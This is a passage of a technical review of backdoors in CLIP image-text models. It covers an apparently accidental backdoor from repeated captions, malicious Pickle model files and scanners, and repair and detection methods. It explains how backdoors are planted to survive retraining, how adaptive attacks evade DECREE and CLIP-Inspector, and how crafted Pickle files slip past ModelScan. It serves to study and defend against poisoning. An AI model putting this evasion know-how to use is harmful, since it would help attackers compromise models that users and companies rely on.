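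### A birthday cake in a published CLIP model

Huang and colleagues found something suspicious in a published CLIP model while testing a method for finding poisoned training data. They had trained a CLIP model on the 2.3 million images they could still download from CC3M, a widely used collection of about three million images and captions from the web. They ranked these images by how isolated their embeddings were compared with those of their neighbours, and checked the top-ranked ones by hand.

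Some of the top images were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. Others were very similar pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The cake pictures appeared 798 times, which is about 0.03% of the data and more than twice the 300 pairs Carlini and Terzis had used to plant a backdoor. Huang and colleagues suspected that the repetition had accidentally created a backdoor.

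To test this, they adapted trigger inversion, the search that Neural Cleanse performs. They started from one of the cake pictures and used the cake caption as the target. When they pasted the resulting pattern onto ImageNet test photographs, their own model assigned 92.38% of them to the target. When they repeated the search on a model that OpenCLIP had released, the success rate was 98.92%.

This kind of search can find a pattern that fools a model even if the model has no backdoor. Huang and colleagues therefore ran two more searches on their own model with "a photo of great white shark" as the target, and the patterns they found succeeded only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. They see the cake's higher success rate as evidence that it is a real backdoor.

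The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shark searches started from random pixels and the cake search started from a cake. A model that connects a checkerboard with basketball has clearly learned something false, because the two are unrelated. But a pattern that began as a picture of a birthday cake may still resemble one, in which case a model that matches it with a birthday cake caption is partly right. A better control would start from a picture of a shark, or repeat the cake search on a CLIP model whose training data lacked these pictures, but Huang and colleagues report neither.

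The link to the OpenCLIP model is also less direct than the paper's abstract suggests. The paper's count of cake pictures is for CC3M, but OpenCLIP trained its model on CC12M, a larger collection. The pictures may well be in both, which would fit the high success rate, but the paper gives no count for CC12M.

The finding shows that a published checkpoint can respond very strongly to a particular pattern without anyone having intended it. It doesn't show how common this is, since the researchers tested one published model for one caption. They also needed the parameters to run the search and a collection of training data to learn which caption to try, and many users lack this access. A customer of an embedding service would have had neither, and someone who had only downloaded the checkpoint would have had to guess the caption.

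None of the studies discussed so far documents a deliberately backdoored CLIP model being used in a real product. The only deliberate backdoors they describe are ones that researchers planted for experiments. This absence is weak evidence that real attacks are rare, because none of the studies tested a broad sample of published CLIP models. An attack would also be hard to notice, since its victims would see only an occasional wrong answer. Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could poison 0.01% of a web-scale data set for $10 by buying expired web domains.

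### Files that run code when they load

Attacks hidden in the model file are better documented than those hidden in the model's behaviour. Many file attacks use Pickle, a Python format that stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. The program that loads the file follows these instructions. Some instructions fetch a function by name and others call it, so an attacker can add a few that run a command on the user's computer during loading, before the model has processed any images.

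In February 2024 the security company JFrog described a model file on Hugging Face that, when loaded, connected to an outside address and gave whoever controlled that address a command line on the user's machine.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a related attack on a software package from Ultralytics, a company known for its object-detection models. Attackers exploited a flaw to publish versions on Python's public package index that secretly installed cryptocurrency miners. Developers noticed that the published package didn't match the project's source code, and teams whose projects depended on it detected the mining on their own machines.

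In both cases the attacker wanted to run code, and the model's accuracy in classifying images did not matter. Malicious code leaves traces such as network connections and a busy processor, which is how developers caught the miners. A backdoor in CLIP's parameters leaves no such traces, because the computer performs the same multiplications and additions as it would for a clean model, only with different numbers.

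This difference may affect which problems developers report. Nguyen, Le and Babar collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and read a sample of 753. Unsafe file loading was among the most frequent issues, and problems with models and data often had no concrete solution. People can only discuss problems they have noticed, so such a sample will contain few discussions of hidden backdoors even if these backdoors are common.

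### What scanners and safe formats establish

A file scanner reads a Pickle file's instructions without running them and looks for functions that could do harm. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined how well this works. They first collected 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), so the format is still in use although safer ones have existed for years.

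Hugging Face's scan had labelled 21 of these files "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues counted all 21 as harmless in their comparison of scanners. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). The number of flagged files is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of attacks. The same caution applies to the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues traced, though their list came from a different scanning service.

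False alarms occur because most scanners judge a function by its name, although the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Judging by name also causes scanners to miss dangerous files. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a number, which the loading program looks up in a table. Qin and colleagues built files that first alter the table, so that a harmless-looking number refers to a function for running system commands. Another scanner, ModelScan, missed all of these files.

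The scanner DITTO simulates the loading process step by step and considers how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in its test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. These results are impressive, but DITTO's developers assembled the test set.

A user can avoid most of this by choosing a format that can't contain instructions, such as Safetensors. It stores only the parameters and a description of how they are arranged, so loading the file runs no code from it. Another option is a restricted loader, which reads Pickle files but allows only approved functions, though it may reject harmless models. One such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

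None of these tools examines what the parameters do. Converting a backdoored CLIP model from Pickle to Safetensors removes any code hidden in the file but keeps the backdoor, because the conversion copies every parameter.

### What signatures and provenance records add

A digital signature can't reveal poisoned training data. A provenance record provides more information than a signature because it lists where a model came from. One proposed version, the AI bill of materials, lists a model's training data, its parent models and the software it depends on. It is based on the component lists that software companies already keep.

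Such a record could have helped with the birthday cake, because a user who knew which data set a checkpoint came from could check for reported problems with that data or search it for captions that appear hundreds of times. But the record would have to be accurate, which usually depends on the publisher's honesty and diligence. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 32% of producers and 20% of consumers expected resistance to tools that generate these records. Producers objected to the work of tracking every source, and one consumer complained that most tools produce invented or incomplete entries because they can't inspect the model's internals.

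An attacker could pass all of these checks while giving mostly accurate information about the model. Suppose someone uses the method of Jia and colleagues to plant a backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP, then publishes the result as a fine-tuned version in Safetensors format, with a valid signature and a record that correctly names OpenAI's model as the parent. A scanner would find no code, and accuracy on ordinary images would hardly fall. Comparing the file with OpenAI's original would show that the parameters had changed, but honest fine-tuning changes them too. To tell a backdoored model from an honestly fine-tuned one, a user would have to test how it responds to images.

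## Experiments on retraining a suspect CLIP

A user who can't tell whether a downloaded checkpoint has a backdoor can retrain it in the hope of removing any that exists.

### Why repair needs parameters and trusted examples

Training changes a model in small steps. At each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient of the loss and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

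new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Without the parameters, a user can't compute this gradient or apply it. Niu and colleagues give this and the computation needed to update so many parameters as reasons to look for other defences in the black-box setting.

A contaminated repair set could preserve the backdoor, but so could a clean one. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to it. If a parameter affects the output only when the trigger is present, its gradient on clean images is zero, and training doesn't change it.

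*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) trained a CLIP model from scratch on three million image-caption pairs, of which 1,500 had a small patch of random noise in the image and a caption about bananas. The model classified 99.94% of images with the patch as bananas. After further ordinary CLIP training on 100,000 clean pairs, the figure was still 99.8%, so a repair method has to do more than continue ordinary training on clean data.

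### CleanCLIP

Bansal and colleagues added a second term to the loss. Each training step starts with 64 clean pairs. The program makes an altered copy of every image, for instance by rotating it or changing its colours, and of every caption, for instance by replacing words with synonyms. The encoders turn the originals and copies into embeddings. The ordinary CLIP loss compares images with captions, while the new term compares images only with images and captions only with captions.

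Let uᵢ be the embedding of image i and u′ᵢ the embedding of its altered copy. The new term for that image is

−log [ exp(s × uᵢ · u′ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(s × uᵢ · u′ₖ) ]

where the sum runs over all the copies in the batch and s is CLIP's scale factor. The term shrinks as an image moves closer to its own copy and further from the copies of other images. Captions get a term of the same form. The total is

L = L(CLIP) + λ × L(self)

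where L(self) averages the new terms and λ sets their weight, normally 1. Ten passes through 100,000 pairs take about 15,600 steps.

A backdoor links a visual pattern to a text. Adding a loss that trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on text alone should weaken that link, while the ordinary loss keeps images and captions aligned. Training with both losses reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.94% to 10.46%, and clean accuracy (CA) fell only from 19.06% to 18.10%. Training with the added loss alone reduced the ASR to 0.9%, but CA fell to 13.05%.

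With fewer clean pairs, how well CleanCLIP worked depended on the trigger. With 10,000 pairs, the attack success rate was still 53% for the noise patch but fell to 5.9% for a faint overlay covering the whole image. With 50,000 pairs, the patch still worked half the time. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell how many pairs are enough.

To test a more accurate model, Bansal and colleagues also planted a backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it, and then repaired it with 250,000 clean image-text pairs. The attack success rate fell from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

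CleanCLIP took its clean pairs from CC3M and assumed that its copy was clean. Huang and colleagues later found 798 near-identical images of birthday cakes in CC3M. If the cakes were equally common in CleanCLIP's copy, a random sample of 100,000 pairs would contain about 35 of them. Retraining on those pairs might have reinforced the accidental backdoor they create while removing the deliberate one, but the experiments didn't test for this.

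### Perturb and Recover

CleanCLIP's use of altered images turned out to depend on a hidden assumption about the trigger. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) replaced the random noise in the patch with coloured stripes one pixel wide. On OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, CleanCLIP reduced the ASR to 14.5% for the noise patch but only to 62.3% for the striped one. Raising λ as high as 1,000 made little difference.

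Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's set of image alterations lowered the ASR after repair from 61.8% to 0.1% against a faint overlay of stripes, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% against an overlay of the word "Watermarked". CleanCLIP apparently works best on triggers that resemble its own alterations, and an attacker can choose one that doesn't.

Their own method, PAR, makes no such guess. It pushes the whole model away from its suspect state and relies on clean pairs to restore its abilities:

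L = L(CLIP) − L(perturb)

The second term is the average squared distance between the new and old embeddings of the same clean images and captions. Because the term has a minus sign, training increases this distance. Each encoder's part of the term switches off when its average distance passes 2.15 and switches on again if the distance falls back below that.

The squared distance between two unit-length embeddings is 2 − 2 × (their cosine similarity), so a squared distance of 2.15 means a similarity of about −0.08. PAR therefore rotates the embedding of an ordinary image by slightly more than 90 degrees. Zero-shot classification still works because the image and text encoders change together, but anything that relies on the old embeddings would stop working. An image-search company would have to recompute its stored embeddings, and the maker of a chatbot built on the frozen image encoder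 would have to retrain the parts attached to it.

With 250,000 clean pairs, PAR reduced the ASR of the striped overlay to 0.1%, with nearly the same CA as CleanCLIP. The striped patch was harder to remove, with an ASR of 42.4%. With only 50,000 pairs, the patch's ASR was 76.8%, and CA was 48.4% instead of 53.0%.

Singh and colleagues also tested how clean the data has to be. With 50 triggered images among the 250,000 pairs, PAR still reduced the ASR of the striped overlay from 95.6% to 10.7%. That is worse than the 0.1% reached with clean data, but it shows that a repair can tolerate some contamination, at least at 0.02%.

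PAR had some success without real images. Using 250,000 synthetic pairs from a text-to-image generator, it reduced the ASR of the striped patch to 15.9% on a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder (a small vision transformer), compared with 50.1% using real pairs. CA was 50.0% with the synthetic pairs and 54.4% with the real ones. With 500,000 synthetic pairs, the ASR was 3.7% and CA was 48.0%. A user without vetted photographs may therefore still be able to repair a model, if they can accept lower accuracy.

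### An attack built to survive retraining

These triggers were fixed patterns that the attacker chose without looking at the model. BadCLIP, which Liang and colleagues published in 2024, is harder to remove. The attacker needs a copy of the model and uses it to design a patch whose effect on the embeddings already suits the target. The attacker then plants the backdoor while keeping the parameters close to their original values. Because the planting changes so little, ordinary retraining probably has less reason to disturb it. (Another attack with the same name works through prompt learning.)

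Two groups got very different results with CleanCLIP against BadCLIP. According to Singh and colleagues, Liang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89.6% after the repair. Singh and colleagues ran CleanCLIP on the model that Liang and colleagues had released, with a higher learning rate and other changes, and got an ASR of 40.1%. CA was almost the same, 54.0% in the first case and 53.8% in the second, so a user who could see only CA could not tell which repair worked better.

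Singh and colleagues partly solved this problem by planting the striped patch in a model, choosing the settings for every repair method on that model, and keeping them for most of the other attacks and encoders. A user could likewise choose settings on a model with a known backdoor before repairing the suspect one. But the settings don't always transfer well. PAR's settings came from a ResNet-50 model, and on ViT-B/32 they left the striped patch with an ASR of 50.1%.

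Attacks have also improved. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports a near-perfect ASR in experiments with nineteen defences, after poisoning 0.3% of the training data. It argues on theoretical grounds that the backdoor persists because the gradients of clean fine-tuning and of the backdoor point in similar directions. If so, a step that improves the model on clean data also helps to preserve the backdoor. These results come from the attack's inventors, and the CleanCLIP figures show how much a defence's performance can depend on who configures it. Still, a user can't assume that a repair that removed the 2024 attack will remove this one.

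### Training added prompts instead of the model

*Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces the large set of captioned images with a few labelled images from the user's own task. Its method, RVPT, freezes all of CLIP's parameters and trains only added prompts, which here are extra lists of numbers that the later layers of the image encoder process alongside the image. The prompts are 0.27% of the model's size. The user still needs the parameters of the layers that process the prompts, because training them requires computing gradients through those layers.

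The loss has two terms:

L = L(classification) + α × L(repel)

The first loss term falls as the model assigns the labelled images to the right classes. The second is the average cosine similarity between the features that each later layer produces with the prompts and those it produced before, so it falls as the two sets of features diverge. Training therefore pushes the encoder to abandon its old features except where they help with classification. A trigger does not help classify clean images, so the encoder should become less sensitive to it.

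On ImageNet, RVPT reduced the ASR to 0.11% or less for five attacks and to 2.76% for BadCLIP, while CA stayed above 61.8%. The abstract reports a drop from 89.70% to 2.76% on BadCLIP, but 89.70% is the ASR after CleanCLIP. Without a defence, the ASR was 99.83%.

These results are excellent for a user who sorts images into a fixed list of classes. The user needs labelled images for those classes, and even one per ImageNet class would mean 1,000 images. The method is also designed to discard features that don't help with the listed classes, so anyone who needs open-ended image search should test that separately.

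Fine-tuning on labelled pictures can remove a simple backdoor even without the special loss. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the whole image encoder on labelled ImageNet pictures, and 5,000 were enough to bring the ASR to zero for all four attacks they tried. But CA was only about 13% with 5,000 pictures, so the user would need more data to make the model useful. With 50,000, CA rose to 41%.

Training a new classifier on top of a frozen encoder is less reliable. Bansal and colleagues found that a linear probe on their poisoned encoder still had an ASR of 89.81%. Zhang and colleagues measured only 3.05% for a similar patch on a different model, but 99.70% for BadCLIP.

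*Neural Antidote* (2025) applies prompt tuning to the texts instead. The user trains the text encoder's input vectors before and after each class name, which moves the class embeddings without changing the model's weights. The image encoder still gives triggered images the same corrupted embeddings, so this repair can protect a classifier that uses the new prompts but not a chatbot or an image search that uses the same image encoder without them.

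### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who knew the trigger could put it on clean images and train the model to ignore it. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) is for a defender who doesn't know the trigger or the target and has no poisoned data. It uses the suspect model to build a substitute for the trigger.

InverTune first identifies the attacker's target class by searching for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes the model misclassify almost any image it is added to. In a backdoored model, the easiest way to cause errors is often to push images towards the target. The defender counts how often the model predicts each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with and without the pattern, and picks the class with the largest increase. On a model backdoored by BadCLIP with the target "mushroom", that class's share of predictions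 rose by 97.23 percentage points, while the next largest increase was 2.13 points, for agaric (a type of mushroom).

The next step is to reconstruct a trigger for that target. InverTune represents it as a pattern t and a mask m that determines where and how strongly the pattern covers the image x:

triggered image = m × t + (1 − m) × x

It adjusts t and m so that the triggered image matches the target class's text better than it matches the texts of other classes. Three other loss terms limit how far the embedding moves, how different the image looks and how large the mask is. For BadCLIP, the reconstructed trigger worked on 89.72% of images, compared with 98.36% for the real one.

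Finally, the defender runs 64 clean images through the model with and without the reconstructed trigger and finds the neurons whose activity changes most. Training adjusts only those neurons, for 200 steps. One part of the loss makes them respond the same way to both versions of an image, and another keeps the similarities between clean images and their texts near their original values. Against BadCLIP, this reduced the ASR to 0.49%, while CA fell from 58.32% to 55.25%.

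The reconstruction is essential. When Sun and colleagues skipped it and trained against the universal pattern directly, the ASR was still 54.33%. Finding the right target also matters. The repair worked almost as well when they assumed the target was agaric, but assuming an unrelated class, bee, left an ASR of 78.88%.

This is a problem if the attacker's target isn't on the defender's list. Sun and colleagues argue that ImageNet's classes cover most cases and that a closely related class can stand in for a missing one. But the targets they tested, such as lemon and ski, were all ImageNet classes. CLIP accepts any text, so an attacker could choose a politician's name or a company's logo, which may not be closely related to any of the 1,000 classes.

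A model can also contain several backdoors. When Sun and colleagues planted four, one round of InverTune left three of them with an ASR of 21% to 23%. A second round reduced the ASR of all four to 2.34% or less. Outside an experiment, the user wouldn't know how many rounds to run.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a similar repair for CLIP models that a supplier has adapted by prompt tuning. The defender adds a reconstructed trigger to a small set of labelled clean images and trains the model to give the correct labels. This reduced the ASR below 10%, so this kind of repair doesn't depend on InverTune's choice of neurons.

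### Requirements and results compared

The table gives each method's requirements according to its own paper. All results are for BadCLIP. Those for CleanCLIP, PAR and InverTune come from Sun and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 encoder, and those for RVPT come from Zhang and colleagues, who used a vision transformer. Without a defence, the ASR was 98.4% and the CA 58.3% in Sun and colleagues' experiments, and 99.8% and 61.3% in Zhang and colleagues'.

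| Method | Parameters | Gradients | Clean data | Labels | Knowledge of the attack | ASR | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | yes, changes both encoders | yes | 100,000 to 250,000 captioned images | no | none, but works best if the trigger resembles its alterations | 75.2% | 54.2% |
| PAR | yes, changes both encoders | yes | 250,000 captioned images, real or synthetic | no | none | 17.8% | 51.0% |
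| RVPT | yes, but trains only added prompts | yes | a few images per class | yes | none | 2.8% | 61.8% |
| InverTune | yes, changes selected neurons | yes | 50,000 images without captions | yes, as described | none, but needs a list of classes that includes the target or a close relative | 0.5% | 55.3% |

InverTune needs neither the attacker's target nor the poisoned data. Sun and colleagues present it as the first defence of its kind to do without them, but CleanCLIP and PAR don't need them either. InverTune uses 50,000 clean images, which Sun and colleagues say is a tenth of what earlier methods require. This is true of their own comparison, in which they gave every rival method 500,000 pairs, but CleanCLIP's main experiments used 100,000, only twice as many as InverTune.

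The comparison may also understate how well PAR works. Sun and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published performance on their larger data set, so they changed its learning rates, cutting the initial one to a tenth of the original. On ViT-B/32, BadCLIP still had an ASR of 76.4% after their version of PAR, while Singh and colleagues had reported 18.2%. The two teams also planted the backdoor differently, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap. InverTune's lead over PAR is probably real on ResNet-50, where PAR did at least as well in Sun and colleagues' tests as in Singh and colleagues', but the size of that lead on other encoders is uncertain.

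### A single cost, partly in accuracy

The main advantage of a repair is that it only has to be done once. InverTune took about two hours on one RTX 4090 graphics card. PAR and CleanCLIP need about 1.5 times as much computation per step as ordinary CLIP training, but Singh and colleagues estimate that the whole repair takes 100 to 1,000 times less computation than training from scratch. Afterwards, processing each image takes the same amount of computation as before, whereas a defence that queries the model repeatedly adds computation for every image.

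One team can also repair an open checkpoint and publish the result for everyone. Other users would have to trust that team, but they could compare its version with the original and test both.

The repaired model is usually less accurate, even though the original may not have had a backdoor. When Singh and colleagues applied PAR to a CLIP model without a backdoor, its CA fell from 59.6% to 54.3%. InverTune lowered the CA of such a model much less, from 59.7% to about 59.1%. This loss matters to anyone who wants to retrain every downloaded model as a precaution, since many of those models will have no backdoor.

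Accuracy can fall further in larger models. On ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder, PAR completely removed the striped-patch backdoor, but CA dropped from 73.5% to 65.8%. The repair set was 1,600 times smaller than the 400 million pairs OpenAI had used, so it was unlikely to restore everything the model had learned from them. InverTune lowered CA by about three points on average, but CA fell from 66.8% to 59.8% on ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 does.

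Repairing a model can damage its other abilities more than its ImageNet accuracy shows. Singh and colleagues also repaired a SigLIP model with a backdoor triggered by the word "Watermarked". Its ImageNet accuracy fell by about five points, from 74.7% to 69.3%. The share of photographs for which it ranked the right caption among its top five results fell by more than twelve points, from 85.1% to 72.7%. A company that uses the model for search should therefore test search before adopting the repaired version.

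### Which requirements are unavoidable

All of these methods need parameters and gradients because they backpropagate a loss through at least part of the model. A customer of an embedding service can train a classifier on the embeddings without this access, but that may give little protection, since BadCLIP had a 99.70% ASR against the linear probe.

CleanCLIP and PAR need captions because their losses compare images with texts. The use of 100,000 or 250,000 pairs is partly a convention that later papers copied from earlier ones. The number a user needs depends on the trigger, the encoder and how much accuracy loss the user can accept. InverTune's formulas use the true class of each clean image, but the model's own predictions might work instead, since a backdoored model classifies clean images normally. InverTune would then need only unlabelled images and a list of classes.

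Researchers also tend to take the clean pairs from the same collection as the poisoned ones, which is convenient but unnecessary. Bansal and colleagues tried CleanCLIP with 100,000 pairs from either MSCOCO or SBU Captions instead. The average ASR over four attacks was 9.8% with MSCOCO and 6.9% with SBU Captions, close to the 7.2% they got with CC3M, but CA fell from about 19% to 15%. A user can therefore repair a model without knowing its training data, but should choose images and captions that resemble that data as closely as possible.

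The researchers in these experiments could test each repaired model with the real trigger. Users of a suspect checkpoint don't have the trigger, so they have to search the model for signs of a backdoor to learn whether it has one.

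## Experiments on inspecting a model before use

The usual way to search a model for a backdoor is trigger inversion, which looks for the smallest alteration that would make the model label almost any picture as, for example, a stop sign. A clean model requires a large alteration, but a small patch may be enough if the model has a backdoor. Trigger inversion therefore treats an unusually small alteration as evidence of a backdoor.

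### One search per class

Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, dates from 2019. Like InverTune, it represents a trigger as a pattern t laid over an image through a mask m. For each class c, it looks for the t and m that minimise a quantity that Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, write in essentially this form:

Σᵢ loss(f(m × t + (1 − m) × xᵢ), c) + β × size(m)

Here the xᵢ are clean images, f is the model, and size(m) is the sum of the mask's values. The first term falls as the model becomes more confident that the altered images belong to class c. The second term keeps the trigger small, and β balances the two. The optimization starts from a random pattern and mask, then repeatedly adjusts both slightly, using the gradient with respect to each, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

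The defender repeats the search for every class and then compares the mask sizes. An anomaly index measures how far each size lies from the median, relative to the typical distance. A class with a small mask and an index above 2 is the suspected target.

With this comparison, the defender doesn't need a clean model as a reference. But it only works with a fixed list of classes, and the search needs a score for each class and the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. Supervised classifiers have a fixed list of classes and output a score for each, and anyone who has the parameters can compute the gradients.

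### An encoder without classes

An image encoder returns an embedding, so a defender who wants to use Neural Cleanse first has to attach a classifier, and the choice of classifier can determine whether the backdoor is detected. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) altered an encoder so that triggered images would get the embedding of a picture of the digit one, and then trained three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18 for the classifier of house-number digits, just above the threshold. The index was 1.23 for a classifier of animals and vehicles and 1.49 for one of traffic signs. Neither had a class for the digit one, so the backdoored encoder passed the test with both.

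In zero-shot classification, the class sentences act as a classifier, so Feng and colleagues overstate the problem when they add that such scanners can't be used there because there is no classifier to scan. Choosing the sentences is difficult, though, because the search, like InverTune's, can miss a target that isn't on the list. Huang and colleagues knew to try the birthday cake caption only because they had found it in training data.

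### DECREE

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, does not need a list. It works because a backdoor of this kind gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding, whatever the target is. In one of their backdoored encoders, adding the trigger to random images raised their average cosine similarity from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

DECREE searches for the smallest mask and pattern that, when applied to a batch of images, raise the average similarity of their embeddings above 0.99. It divides the mask's size by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. Because it runs a single search instead of one per class, it took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders, compared with several minutes for Neural Cleanse. The experiments used 1,000 unlabelled images, though 50 were enough in one test.

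In a test on 444 encoders, DECREE caught 330 of the 333 with a backdoor and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. It missed three of the 36 CLIP encoders that Feng and colleagues had backdoored through poisoned captions, and no others. They suggest that varied captions give the attack several targets, so the triggered images cluster less tightly. Triggered images had an average similarity of only 0.78 in Carlini and Terzis's experiment, which also used varied captions. DECREE might need a larger mask to reach a similarity of 0.99 on such a model, which would make the model look clean.

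Feng and colleagues mostly tested strong backdoors with small patches as triggers. DECREE missed an attack called CTRL, whose trigger spreads over the whole image. An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart. This raised the relative mask size to 0.14, above the threshold, so the encoder passed inspection, but the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues see this loss as a deterrent, but it may not deter someone who wants to get pictures past a content filter and can try another picture when one fails.

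DECREE's search uses no texts. Feng and colleagues describe the mask and pattern as trainable variables that they optimise through the encoder, which normally requires gradients, and they don't claim that DECREE works with queries alone. A customer of an embedding service could compute the similarities that DECREE uses, but not the gradients that guide its search. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy instead list DECREE among the black-box defences, which they define as relying solely on queries, and write that it clusters the embeddings of image and text pairs.

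### A backdoor outside the encoders

DECREE also can't find a backdoor in another part of the system. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) considers a company that sends its labelled images to an outside firm, which adapts CLIP to the company's task by prompt tuning and returns the finished model. The firm leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only a small added network, the meta-net. For each image, the meta-net produces extra input vectors for the text encoder, so the embeddings of the class names depend on the image:

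logit(c) = s × (u(x) · v(c, h(x)))

Here u(x) is the embedding of image x, h(x) is the output of the meta-net, and v is the resulting embedding of class c.

A dishonest firm can train the meta-net to react to a faint pattern in the image. The pattern barely moves the image's embedding, but it changes the meta-net's output, which moves the class embeddings until the attacker's class is the best match. DECREE would give the same result for this model as for the original CLIP, because the image encoder is the same. Confirming that both encoders match OpenAI's published files wouldn't help the company either, because that doesn't check the meta-net.

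CLIP-Inspector searches the whole classifier instead. The defender, perhaps an auditor whom the company hires, needs the model's parameters, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images. These images can come from outside the company's task, because the trigger should push any picture into the target class. For each class c, the auditor looks for a pattern δ that maximises the average of

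l(c, x + δ) − max l(k, x + δ), over all classes k other than c

where l is the cosine similarity between the image and the class. This is the margin by which c beats its strongest rival. No pixel value may change by more than 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the pattern can cover the whole image but has to be faint.

Using the margin helps because a pattern that raises the similarity to c may also raise the similarity to other classes. On models backdoored with BadCLIP (the prompt-learning attack, not the one by Liang and colleagues), patterns found with the margin worked on 91% of images, compared with 78% for patterns found by raising the similarity to c alone.

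The search takes 32 gradient steps per class. The auditor then records how often the pattern works on other images and how low the loss was during the search, where the loss is the negative of the margin. The decision rule has three steps:

1. Express both numbers as standard deviations from the average over all classes.
2. Subtract the loss figure from the success figure, and standardise the results again.
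3. Flag the model if any class scores 2 or more.

On one model with the BadCLIP backdoor, the reconstructed pattern sent 94.7% of images to the attacker's class, while no other class exceeded 28.5%. On the clean model for the same data set, the highest figure for any class was 33.9%.

### How reliable the verdicts are

*CLIP-Inspector* reports results for 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten data sets. The method classified 47 correctly (94%), missing two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, a related method. Both of these favour patterns that change few pixels, so they are poorly suited to finding a faint trigger that covers the whole image.

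All three errors were on data sets whose classes are hard to tell apart: aircraft types, textures and satellite images. The clean model that the method flagged classified only about 37% of aircraft correctly.

Ten clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, because one error in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. If the rate is 10% and one delivered model in 100 has a backdoor, an auditor would see about ten false alarms for every real one. The company can tolerate a false alarm here because it already has labelled images and can repair the model. Repairing the backdoored models in the experiments left their average accuracy at about 81%.

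The threshold of 2 also looks low. If the scores of 50 harmless classes followed a normal distribution, the highest would exceed 2 in about two-thirds of clean models. This didn't happen, which may be because the developers treat a score as invalid when the reconstructed pattern works on fewer than half of the images. That condition appears in the supplement but isn't part of the main decision rule. The developers also suggest setting the threshold using a few models known to be clean or backdoored, which would be safer for an auditor.

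This condition matters for their test of an attacker who knows about the method. The attacker trains the model to react to the exact trigger and ignore slightly altered versions, so that an approximate reconstruction fails. This cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 64%, and the developers say the method still found eight of ten backdoors. They excluded one model because its reconstructed pattern worked on only 31.0% of images, but apparently counted another whose pattern worked on 31.5%. Excluding both would leave seven.

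Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, while Neural Cleanse took six hours and Pixel Backdoor eight. At the same rate, 1,000 classes would take up to 20 hours, or longer if comparing each class with 999 others slows every step. The average success of the reconstructed patterns fell from 95% with 1,000 images to 89% with 500 and 60% with 100.

The method also found backdoors in three models whose image encoder the developers had poisoned directly, without a meta-net. This suggests that it could inspect an ordinary CLIP checkpoint, but the attacker's class was on the list in these tests. A company with a fixed set of classes can use its own list, because its classifier can't output a class outside that list. Someone who uses CLIP for open-ended search has no such list. DECREE doesn't need one, so a user who has the parameters could cover more cases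 by running both methods.

### Estimating gradients from queries

A user without the parameters can still estimate a gradient. The simplest way is to change each pixel value slightly in turn, send each altered image to the model and measure how much the score changes. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so this takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unaltered image. At Google's price of $0.0001 per image, the queries cost about $15, and at 600 requests a minute they take more than four hours. The resulting estimate is enough for only one step of the search on one image.

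A cheaper way is to change all the values at once in a random direction. If the score rises, the gradient points partly in that direction, and if it falls, partly in the opposite one. Averaging over n random directions gives the estimate

gradient ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [(f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x)) / σ] × uᵢ

where f is the score, each uᵢ is a list of random numbers and σ is a small step size. The estimate is right on average but noisy, because each uᵢ points mostly in directions that have nothing to do with the gradient.

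The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient measures how bad the noise is. For normally distributed random numbers and a small σ, this cosine is roughly √(n / (n + d)), where d is the number of pixel values. The table applies this formula to three image sizes.

| Image size | Pixel values | Cosine with 200 directions | Directions needed for a cosine of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
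| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.25 | about 200 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.13 | about 800 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.04 | about 9,800 |

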